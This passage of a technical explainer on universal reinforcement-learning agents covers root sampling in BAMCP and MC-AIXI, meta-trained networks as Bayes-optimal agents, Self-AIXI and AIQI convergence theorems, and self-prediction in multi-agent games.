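It also made planning in an infinite grid possible. Each column $i$ of the grid had a hidden parameter $p_i$ and each row $j$ a hidden parameter $q_j$, and a cell contained a reward with probability $p_i q_j$. Observing one cell therefore changed the agent's beliefs about its whole row and column, and the program could only approximate the posterior, using a slow random-sampling method. BAMCP earned more reward when it had more planning time, and more with the correct prior than with one that swapped the row and column parameters.

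In these tests the agent could always see its current state, so the results can't be compared directly with MC-AIXI's. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) extended root sampling to environments with hidden states and proved that it still converges. According to *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), BAMCP's successes were in problems with discrete states and actions.

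### Would root sampling make MC-AIXI faster?

For each move in the cheese maze, MC-AIXI makes about 3.6 million changes to its context trees and then reverses them, which takes about 7.2 million operations in total.

Root sampling would work with context trees too. To draw a tree from the posterior, a program can start at the root and stop at each node $n$ above the maximum depth with probability

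$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(n)}{P_w(n)},$$

using the two quantities that context tree weighting already calculates. In the earlier two-bit example, this gives (1/16) ÷ (5/32) = 2/5 at the root, the posterior of the tree with no splits. Where the walk stops, the program draws a probability for the next bit from the posterior at that leaf. It has to explore only the branches that the simulation uses, and it must remember its draws until the simulation ends.

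If the walks stopped after ten levels on average, 500 simulations of 8 cycles with 9 percept bits would visit 360,000 nodes, a twentieth of the current number of operations. The real saving would be smaller because random draws also take time. Updating beliefs in MC-AIXI already takes little computation, so root sampling would change the computation time by a constant factor.

The method matters much more when updating is slow. Suppose recalculating a posterior or drawing an environment from it takes 10 milliseconds. Updating at each of the 4,000 imagined steps would take 40 seconds per move, while drawing 500 environments would take 5 seconds.

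The search tree doesn't get smaller in either case, so planning over a longer horizon still needs just as many simulations. Guez and colleagues tried merging histories that lead to the same posterior, but found only a marginal improvement. They also point out that UCT has no guarantee for a limited number of simulations and can take a long time to find a good plan among generally poor ones.

Even a single choice can require very precise estimates. In one of their tests, a known lever gives 0.5 per pull, and the posterior for the other lever has a mean of 0.472. With a discount factor of 0.95, pulling the uncertain lever first has a total value of 10.088, compared with 10.084 for pulling the known one first. The information from pulling the uncertain lever is just valuable enough to justify the lower immediate reward, but a search needs many simulations to detect the difference.

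### Learning how to finish a simulation

Better rollouts can let a search include the benefit of information beyond the edge of its tree. In the earlier example of the walk to an informative sign, rollouts that followed the sign would earn 0.8 per cycle instead of 0.55, so the search would detect the value of the walk much sooner.

BAMCP learns its rollout policy by Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action in each state, from real experience. Half the time, a rollout takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it acts at random so that it doesn't rely too heavily on what the agent already knows. The estimates depend only on the state, so information the agent gains during the simulation can't affect which actions the rollout takes.

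The learned rollouts with which Veness and colleagues improved MC-AIXI's performance in the cheese maze could respond to such information, at least in principle. They follow predictions of ρUCT's choices, and since these predictions can depend on recent percepts, a rollout could follow a sign that it has just passed. But the predictor has no examples to learn from if the agent has never reached a sign. (Self-AIXI, a later variant of AIXI, uses predictions of its own actions in place of a full search.)

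### Training a network to adapt

A designer can also do nearly all the computation in training, before the agent begins its task. In memory-based meta-learning, a neural network with memory goes through many short episodes, each in a new environment drawn from a chosen distribution. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase its average reward. Afterwards the network adapts using only its memory, like the networks trained on random programs.

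Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this should produce Bayesian behaviour. If training draws environments $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_N$ with probabilities $w(\nu)$, the average value of a policy $\pi$ approaches

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} V_{\nu_n}(\pi) \;\to\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V_\nu(\pi) = V_\xi(\pi).$$

A policy's average reward in training is its value under the mixture, so the policy that maximizes this average is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution. That policy explores whenever exploring increases its expected total reward within an episode.

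The network never calculates a posterior. Among training episodes that begin with the same history, the environments occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities, for the same reason as in root sampling. Training therefore shows the network which actions work best on average after that history. After training, the planner chooses an action with a single pass through the network instead of simulating thousands of percepts.

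The argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 20-step episodes on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever tasks for which the Bayesian solution could be calculated. Over 10 training runs and 500 test episodes per task, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

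Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states by training a second network to translate the first one's memory into the counts that a Bayesian agent would keep. This worked well, but translating the counts into the network's memory was less reliable, probably because the memory also recorded irrelevant details. For example, a Bayesian agent that predicts coin tosses treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same evidence, but the network may store them differently.

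The translation is weaker evidence than the behaviour. In the lever tasks, the translation often worked about as well for an untrained network's memory, which may simply record everything it receives. The tasks were also simple enough to have exact solutions, and the researchers say training may not find the optimal policy in more complex ones.

### Outside the training distribution

Even a perfectly trained network is Bayes-optimal only for the environments and episode lengths it was trained on. Suppose the training episodes last 20 cycles and offer the steady lever and the doubtful one, which is good with probability 0.04. Trying the doubtful lever is worthwhile only if more than 24 cycles remain, so the network should learn never to try it. If the agent then acts for 1,000 cycles, it will still ignore the doubtful lever, although a single test would raise its expected total reward by about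 19.5.

Mikulik and colleagues found that their networks coped when episodes were extended to 30 steps, but this is a small extension. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes greater difficulties with long lifetimes. A sequence model can read only a limited amount of history, and its predictions improve less and less as that history grows, so its weights may need further updates. The paper also cites evidence that large models trained on broad data often give probabilities that differ from the true Bayesian ones.

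Training can also teach the network to favour one action regardless of context instead of adapting. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language models to act over long periods, analyses this in a problem with two contexts and two actions, where one part of the model's preference for an action depends on the context and another part doesn't. It proves that REINFORCE, a standard training method, produces a policy that uses the context if the two contexts are balanced enough in training. If one context is too common, the model learns a general preference for the action that suits that context, and performs poorly when the proportions change. A Bayesian agent that could see the context would not make this mistake, so the problem is caused by the training and not by the Bayesian objective.

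More varied training data can help if the designer knows how environments differ. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) approximates how transitions and rewards would change if a parameter of the environment shifted slightly, and uses the approximation to generate training data for similar environments. In its experiments, the added data improved performance on unfamiliar parameter values. The method depends on small changes in the parameter having small, regular effects, so it would not prepare an agent for an environment with entirely different rules.

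### Long horizons and difficult posteriors

Meta-training doesn't remove the problem of long horizons, because the network still has to discover useful experiments during training. In the earlier walk to a sign, random actions complete ten steps after about 2,000 cycles on average, which is easy to simulate, but 50 steps would take about $2 \times 10^{15}$ cycles. The designer could start with shorter walks or reward the agent for gaining information, but would need to know what kind of exploration the task will require. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* shows that networks can efficiently calculate some rewards for information gain under certain conditions. Extending the approach to general Bayes-adaptive problems, where actions have lasting effects, remains an open problem.

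Root sampling has a different limitation: it needs a practical way to draw environments from the posterior. This is available for context trees and simple transition counts, but not for a class of arbitrary programs. The obvious method is to sample programs from the prior and keep those that reproduce the agent's history. If the programs that fit have a total prior weight of $2^{-40}$, only about one sample in a trillion will pass, so the method is too slow even if every program runs quickly.

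Meta-training needs only samples from the prior, which are easy to generate. But if the agent took the same actions in training, the history in question would occur in only about one in a trillion episodes. The network would almost certainly never encounter it and would have to generalise from other histories, with no guarantee that its response would be close to the Bayesian one.

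## Can an agent learn what to do instead of planning it?

An agent that searches before every move discards most of its work. MC-AIXI, for example, runs hundreds of simulations, takes one action, and starts again after the next percept. Meta-training does the work in advance, but someone has to choose the training environments. Two variants of AIXI instead learn to make predictions from their own history and use them in place of a search. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, while AIQI predicts how much reward tends to follow.

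### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, which adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies to AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments. Each policy $\pi$ in a class $\mathcal{P}$ has a weight $\omega(\pi)$. The agent updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each of its own actions, just as it updates the weights of environments after each percept. The mixture $\zeta$ is therefore a self-model that gives the probability of each action the agent might take next.

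The agent uses the two mixtures to calculate a Q-value for each available action. This is the reward it can expect if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts:

$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) = \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$$

Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q-value. AIXI's formula maximises over actions at every future cycle, while Self-AIXI's does so only at the present cycle. This single maximisation makes the agent act slightly better than its self-model predicted. The self-model learns from the better action once it enters the history, and the next Q-values are based on the improved behaviour. Many such small improvements can add up to a long plan.

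The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero similarly train a network to predict the moves their search selects, then use it to guide later searches. Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of when this works. Their agent still has to estimate its Q-values, for instance by simulating futures from both mixtures, but it doesn't have to search those futures for the best later actions.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

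The main theorem compares Self-AIXI's policy $\pi_S$ with AIXI under the same mixture. For every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu\big[V^*_\xi(h_t) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_t)\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

From any history Self-AIXI reaches, its expected shortfall relative to AIXI goes to zero over time. If the mixture also learns to predict what would happen under AIXI's policy, the two agents' values in the true environment converge too. An agent that converges to AIXI also shares AIXI's faults, so it may stop exploring too early.

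The theorem has two assumptions. The first, called a grain of truth, is that the class $\mathcal{P}$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting classes satisfy this assumption, and Meulemans and colleagues later showed that reflective oracles provide such a class.

The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns actions the agent doesn't take. A small game shows why the proof needs it. In each round, the agent presses left or right three times. Pressing right all three times earns a reward of 1, starting with left earns 0.3, and anything else earns 0. The agent knows these rules and, for simplicity, considers only the current round's reward.

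Suppose the self-model contains two policies that both open with left. After an opening right, the first would press right twice more, and the second would press at random. The first has a weight of 0.04. The Q-value of opening with right is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 1/4 = 0.28, which is less than 0.3, so the agent opens with left. If it did open with right, it would always press right twice more, since nothing else would earn a reward. The first policy is therefore its actual policy, and the class contains a grain of truth. But the agent never opens with right, so its history never distinguishes the two policies, and it earns 0.3 per round forever, whereas AIXI would earn 1.

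The second assumption excludes such cases. It requires the expected shortfall after the worst possible next action to be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected shortfall on the agent's own path, with $1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the first shortfall can exceed the second by at most about 1%. In the game, the shortfall for the rest of the round is 0 after a left and 0.72 after a right.

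Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic classes, but they don't derive it from the agent's definition. Kim and Lee call such assumptions ad hoc and credit Cole Wyeth with pointing out that they lack justification. A further theorem states that Self-AIXI is self-optimising wherever AIXI is, but it also requires the self-model's value to keep up with that of the self-optimising policies. Catt and colleagues have not yet shown that any interesting pair of classes meets all these conditions.

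### Self-prediction inside a search

The experiments in the same paper test a more modest idea by comparing two agents, MC-AIXI and MC-Self-AIXI, that both plan with ρUCT and learn with context trees. MC-AIXI chooses actions at random in its rollouts, while MC-Self-AIXI uses a second context-tree model that predicts its own choices. Veness and colleagues tried much the same thing in a preliminary experiment in 2010.

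Each agent ran once in each environment for 10,000 cycles, with 500 simulations per move. The table shows the average reward over the last 2,000 cycles, next to the near-optimal scores from 2010. Every poker reward appears to have 2 added to it, so the poker score in the last column does too.

| Environment | Random rollouts | Self-predicting rollouts | Near-optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
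| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Four-by-four grid | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 | 2.06 |

Catt and colleagues see no significant difference in the last two games. The large gaps in the mazes could come from a single unlucky start, since each agent had only one run in each maze. The probability of a random move started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.1% per cycle, allowing only about 200 in the whole run. An average of −1 in the cheese maze is the reward for wandering through empty cells without finding the cheese, and 0 in the grid means that the agent didn't reach the goal. Self-prediction didn't replace search here, since both agents still ran 500 simulations per move.

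### AIQI: predicting the reward directly

Kim and Lee drop the environment model as well. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), learns only how much reward follows each action if it keeps behaving as it does. Such model-free methods dominate practical reinforcement learning, but every earlier agent with comparable guarantees in general environments used a model.

AIQI predicts its return over the next $H$ cycles, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$:

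$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H} \rfloor}{M}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps returns in the same range. Rounding the return leaves only $M$ possible values, so a sequence predictor can treat it as one more symbol in the history.

The predictor needs past returns next to the actions that preceded them to learn which returns follow which actions. The most recent returns aren't available yet because they depend on future rewards. AIQI therefore inserts a return only every $N$ cycles, counting back from the present, with $N$ at least as large as $H$.

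For example, let $H = 2$, $N = 3$, $\gamma = 1/2$ and $M = 4$. The return at cycle $t$ is then $\frac12 r_t + \frac14 r_{t+1}$. Suppose the first six rewards were 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the agent is about to act in cycle 7. It inserts the returns for cycles 1 and 4, which are 1/2 and 3/4:

$$a_1\,\boxed{\tfrac12}\,e_1\;\; a_2 e_2\;\; a_3 e_3\;\; a_4\,\boxed{\tfrac34}\,e_4\;\; a_5 e_5\;\; a_6 e_6\;\; a_7\,\boxed{?}$$

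The return for cycle 6 would depend on the reward in cycle 7, which the agent hasn't received. In cycle 8, the insertions move along by one, to cycles 2 and 5:

$$a_1 e_1\;\; a_2\,\boxed{0}\,e_2\;\; a_3 e_3\;\; a_4 e_4\;\; a_5\,\boxed{\tfrac12}\,e_5\;\; a_6 e_6\;\; a_7 e_7\;\; a_8\,\boxed{?}$$

The agent uses a separate predictor for each of these $N$ patterns. The predictor used in cycle 7 is next used in cycle 10, by which time the agent can fill in the return for cycle 7. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture whose weights depend only on how well its members have predicted returns, not observations or actions.

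In each cycle, AIQI works as follows:

1. For each possible action, the current predictor gives a probability for every possible return.
2. The agent averages the returns to get a Q-value for each action.
3. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest Q-value, and otherwise it picks an action at random.
4. It adds the action and the new percept to its history.

In cycle 7, the predictor might expect a return of 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability if the agent goes left. If the agent goes right, it might expect 1/2 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The Q-values are then 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the agent goes left with probability 0.95.

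AIQI does not simulate future percepts, but its predictions still concern its own behaviour, because the return from an action depends on what the agent does next. If it learns to act better, its returns rise and the predictors have to adjust.

### How good AIQI becomes

The guarantee again requires a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's class must contain the probabilities of AIQI's returns in the true environment, which depend on AIQI's own policy. Reflective oracles provide a suitable class here too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is then strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, so with probability 1 its shortfall relative to the best policy eventually stays within $\varepsilon$. The theorem that rules this out for deterministic agents doesn't apply to AIQI because some of its moves are random.

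The designer can choose any $\varepsilon$ above zero, but a small one takes a lot of computation. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires $\tau$ of at most 0.001, at least 1,000 possible returns, a return horizon of 66 cycles and 104 separate predictors.

The proof first shows that the mixture's predictions converge to the correct predictor's along the agent's own history. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, because the mixture gives any sequence of returns at least a fixed share of the probability that the correct predictor gives it. Convergence alone is no better than the guarantee that the pessimist at the two levers already has.

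The random moves extend the result to plans that the agent isn't following. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, any particular sequence of $L$ actions has a probability of at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^L$. A lasting error about such a plan would therefore cause a smaller but lasting error in the agent's predictions about its own future. Those errors vanish, so errors about the plan must vanish too. This step requires $N$ to exceed $H$, so that the predictor for the end of the plan already has all its past returns when the plan begins.

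Once the Q-values are accurate, each single choice is nearly the best one, given how the agent will act later. Let $\delta_1(h)$ be the loss from a single choice and $\delta_\infty(h)$ the full shortfall relative to the optimal policy. Then

$$\delta_\infty(h) \;\le\; \delta_1(h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(h')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the history one cycle later, after the action for which the agent's Q-value falls furthest short of the optimal one. Applying this $L$ times leaves a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$ and a discounted sum of single-choice losses. In the numerical example, $L$ is 39. The remainder is at most 0.02. Rounding, the limited return horizon and the random moves contribute at most 0.06, and the prediction errors at most 0.02 once they are small enough, for a total of 0.1.

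The proof requires the prediction error on the agent's own history to fall to roughly the probability of a particular plan, which may be only about $10^{-129}$ for a 39-step plan with two actions. AIQI may do well long before the error is that small, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of when.

A second theorem states that AIQI is asymptotically $\varepsilon$-Bayes-optimal, so it comes within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value under AIXI's own mixture. The shortfall under the mixture is at most the posterior-weighted average of the shortfalls in the separate environments, and in any environment that keeps its weight, the shortfall eventually stays within $\varepsilon$. This is consistent with AIXI's failure to explore because the theorem compares the two agents on AIQI's history, where AIQI's random moves have already supplied the missing evidence.

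The same method repairs Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee let it take a random action with probability $\tau$ and prove asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality without the off-policy assumption, although the policy class must still contain the agent's own policy. In the three-press game, the agent now occasionally opens with right and then presses right twice more. One such round raises the weight of its actual policy from 0.04 to about 0.14, ignoring the small effect of further random moves. The Q-value of opening with right rises from 0.28 to about 0.36, so the agent switches to the better opening. However, $\varepsilon$ can't go to zero while $\tau$ stays fixed.

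### Learning from another player's history

AIXI has an off-policy guarantee, which means it can learn from actions that somebody else chose. Kim and Lee use a game like the one with three presses to prove that AIQI lacks this guarantee.

Suppose AIQI only watches while another player makes the choices. After opening with right, this player chooses right twice more only 15% of the time, so opening with right earns 0.15 on average, while opening with left always earns 0.3. AIQI's predictors learn these averages correctly, so it prefers to open with left. An agent with a model of the environment would learn from the same data that choosing right three times always earns 1.

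If AIQI took over, its random moves would eventually correct the mistake. After happening to open with right, it would prefer to complete the sequence, and the recorded returns for that opening would improve. But it can't make full use of an expert's or a beginner's experience without acting for itself.

### AIQI with context trees

Kim and Lee's experiments used context tree weighting to predict returns, with one context-tree model for each of the $N$ patterns. The table shows the settings and how much prediction each decision requires. AIQI needs one probability for each combination of action and return, while MC-AIXI samples a percept for each cycle of each simulation.

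| Environment | $H$ and $N$ | Possible returns | Tree depth | AIQI: probabilities per move | MC-AIXI: sampled percepts per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 9 | 32 | 27 | up to 800 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 9 | 42 | 18 | up to 400 |
| Four-by-four grid | 12 | 13 | 96 | 52 | up to 480 |

AIQI ran for 100,000 cycles, ten times as many as MC-AIXI. Its exploration rate started at 0.999 and fell to a minimum of 0.01, so about a tenth of its moves overall were random. Kim and Lee plot recent average reward against computing time and give no final scores. AIQI did better in all three games, though only against the cut-down MC-AIXI described earlier.

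Part of the advantage comes from the extra experience that AIQI could gather in the time it saved. This comparison is fair in a simulated game, where another cycle is easy to run, but it would be less fair for a robot, which might have plenty of time to think but few chances to act.

The experiments also don't test the theorem. They set $N$ equal to $H$, which removes the extra cycles that the proof relies on, and they allow only nine possible returns, so the rounding is coarse. Context trees of limited depth don't contain a grain of truth either, because AIQI's choices depend on counts from its whole history.

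### Predicting oneself among others

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. An action changes only the weights of policies, and a percept changes only the weights of environments. Embedded universal predictive intelligence, a framework from Meulemans and colleagues, instead uses a single mixture over universes, each of which describes the agent's policy and its environment together, so the agent's own action can change what it expects from the rest of the world.

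The simplest agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe chooses actions as Self-AIXI does, by maximising over its next action and using its self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. Other versions plan $k$ steps ahead before they rely on the self-model. Once the self-model has learned to predict $k$-step planning, planning another $k$ steps amounts to planning $2k$ steps ahead, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues report that, under additional assumptions, this process converges to infinite-horizon planning for any $k$.

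The joint mixture matters most when other agents resemble the agent itself. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player nothing. Suppose the agent gives probability $q$ to facing an exact copy that will make the same choice. It thinks that any other opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and its own choice tells it nothing about which kind of opponent it faces. Then

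$$\text{cooperate: } 2\cdot\frac{1+q}{2} = 1+q, \qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2\cdot\frac{1-q}{2} = 2-q,$$

so it cooperates if $q$ is greater than 1/2. An agent with separate beliefs assigns the opponent the same probability of cooperating whatever it does itself, so defecting always looks better by 1.

Decision theorists have long disputed whether the first agent reasons correctly. Its choice is evidence about the copy's choice but doesn't cause it. Causal decision theory ignores such evidence and recommends defecting, while evidential decision theory counts it. Meulemans and colleagues adopt a form of the evidential theory, partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it fits the conditional probabilities that today's sequence models estimate.

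The joint beliefs can also improve prediction. Suppose ten policies are equally likely for the agent and for its opponent. If the agent is certain that both use the same policy, each pair it considers has a weight of 1/10, and its total logarithmic loss is at most 2.3 nats. With separate beliefs, each pair has a weight of 1/100, and the bound is 4.6 nats. An agent that wrongly expects similarity learns more slowly, or not at all if it has ruled out the truth. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours similarity, because a program that describes two copies of an agent can be shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents.

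If the agents' mixtures contain a grain of truth, their behaviour in repeated games approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Untested beliefs may still be false, so an agent that predicts itself can still be misled by a dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues note that this danger exists wherever agents have to learn the rewards.

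AIQI's random moves do test such beliefs. Kim and Lee prove that a group of AIQI agents converges to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if each agent's predictors contain a grain of truth about the returns it gets when interacting with the others. The agents don't need to know the rewards in advance.

### What takes the place of the search

| Agent | What it learns to predict | Work before each action | What its classes must contain | Exploration |
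|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | percepts | full expectimax | the true environment | only when its prior favours it |
| Self-AIXI with random moves | percepts and its own actions | estimating each action's value under the self-model | the true environment and its own policy | constant rate |
| AIQI | its own returns | one set of predictions per action | the probabilities of its own returns | constant rate |

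AIXI has to represent only the world outside the agent, whereas the other two also have to represent the results of their own learning. This is difficult for an ordinary program, because a predictor simple enough to run quickly will usually be simpler than the agent that contains it.

Constant exploration causes a different problem. With $\tau = 0.001$ and four actions, one of which is always fatal, AIQI takes the fatal action while exploring about once in 4,000 cycles, and its chance of surviving 20,000 cycles is under 1%.

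AIQI also gives up the option of using one model for many goals. If the rewards change, it has to learn its returns again.

Models trained to predict value offer a middle way. MuZero, for example, searches with a learned model trained to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves instead of complete observations. A model is value-equivalent if, for a given set of policies, it yields the same values as the true environment. Such a model can leave out anything that doesn't affect those values. In the earlier example with ten random bits in every observation, a search with a value-equivalent model could treat all the resulting percepts as one.

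The agent can still look ahead, so it doesn't depend entirely on the rewards its past behaviour earned. But its model is reliable only for the policies and rewards it was trained on, and a search may try other policies. In their comparison of methods, Catt and colleagues list MuZero as practical but not Bayes-optimal, and Self-AIXI as the reverse.
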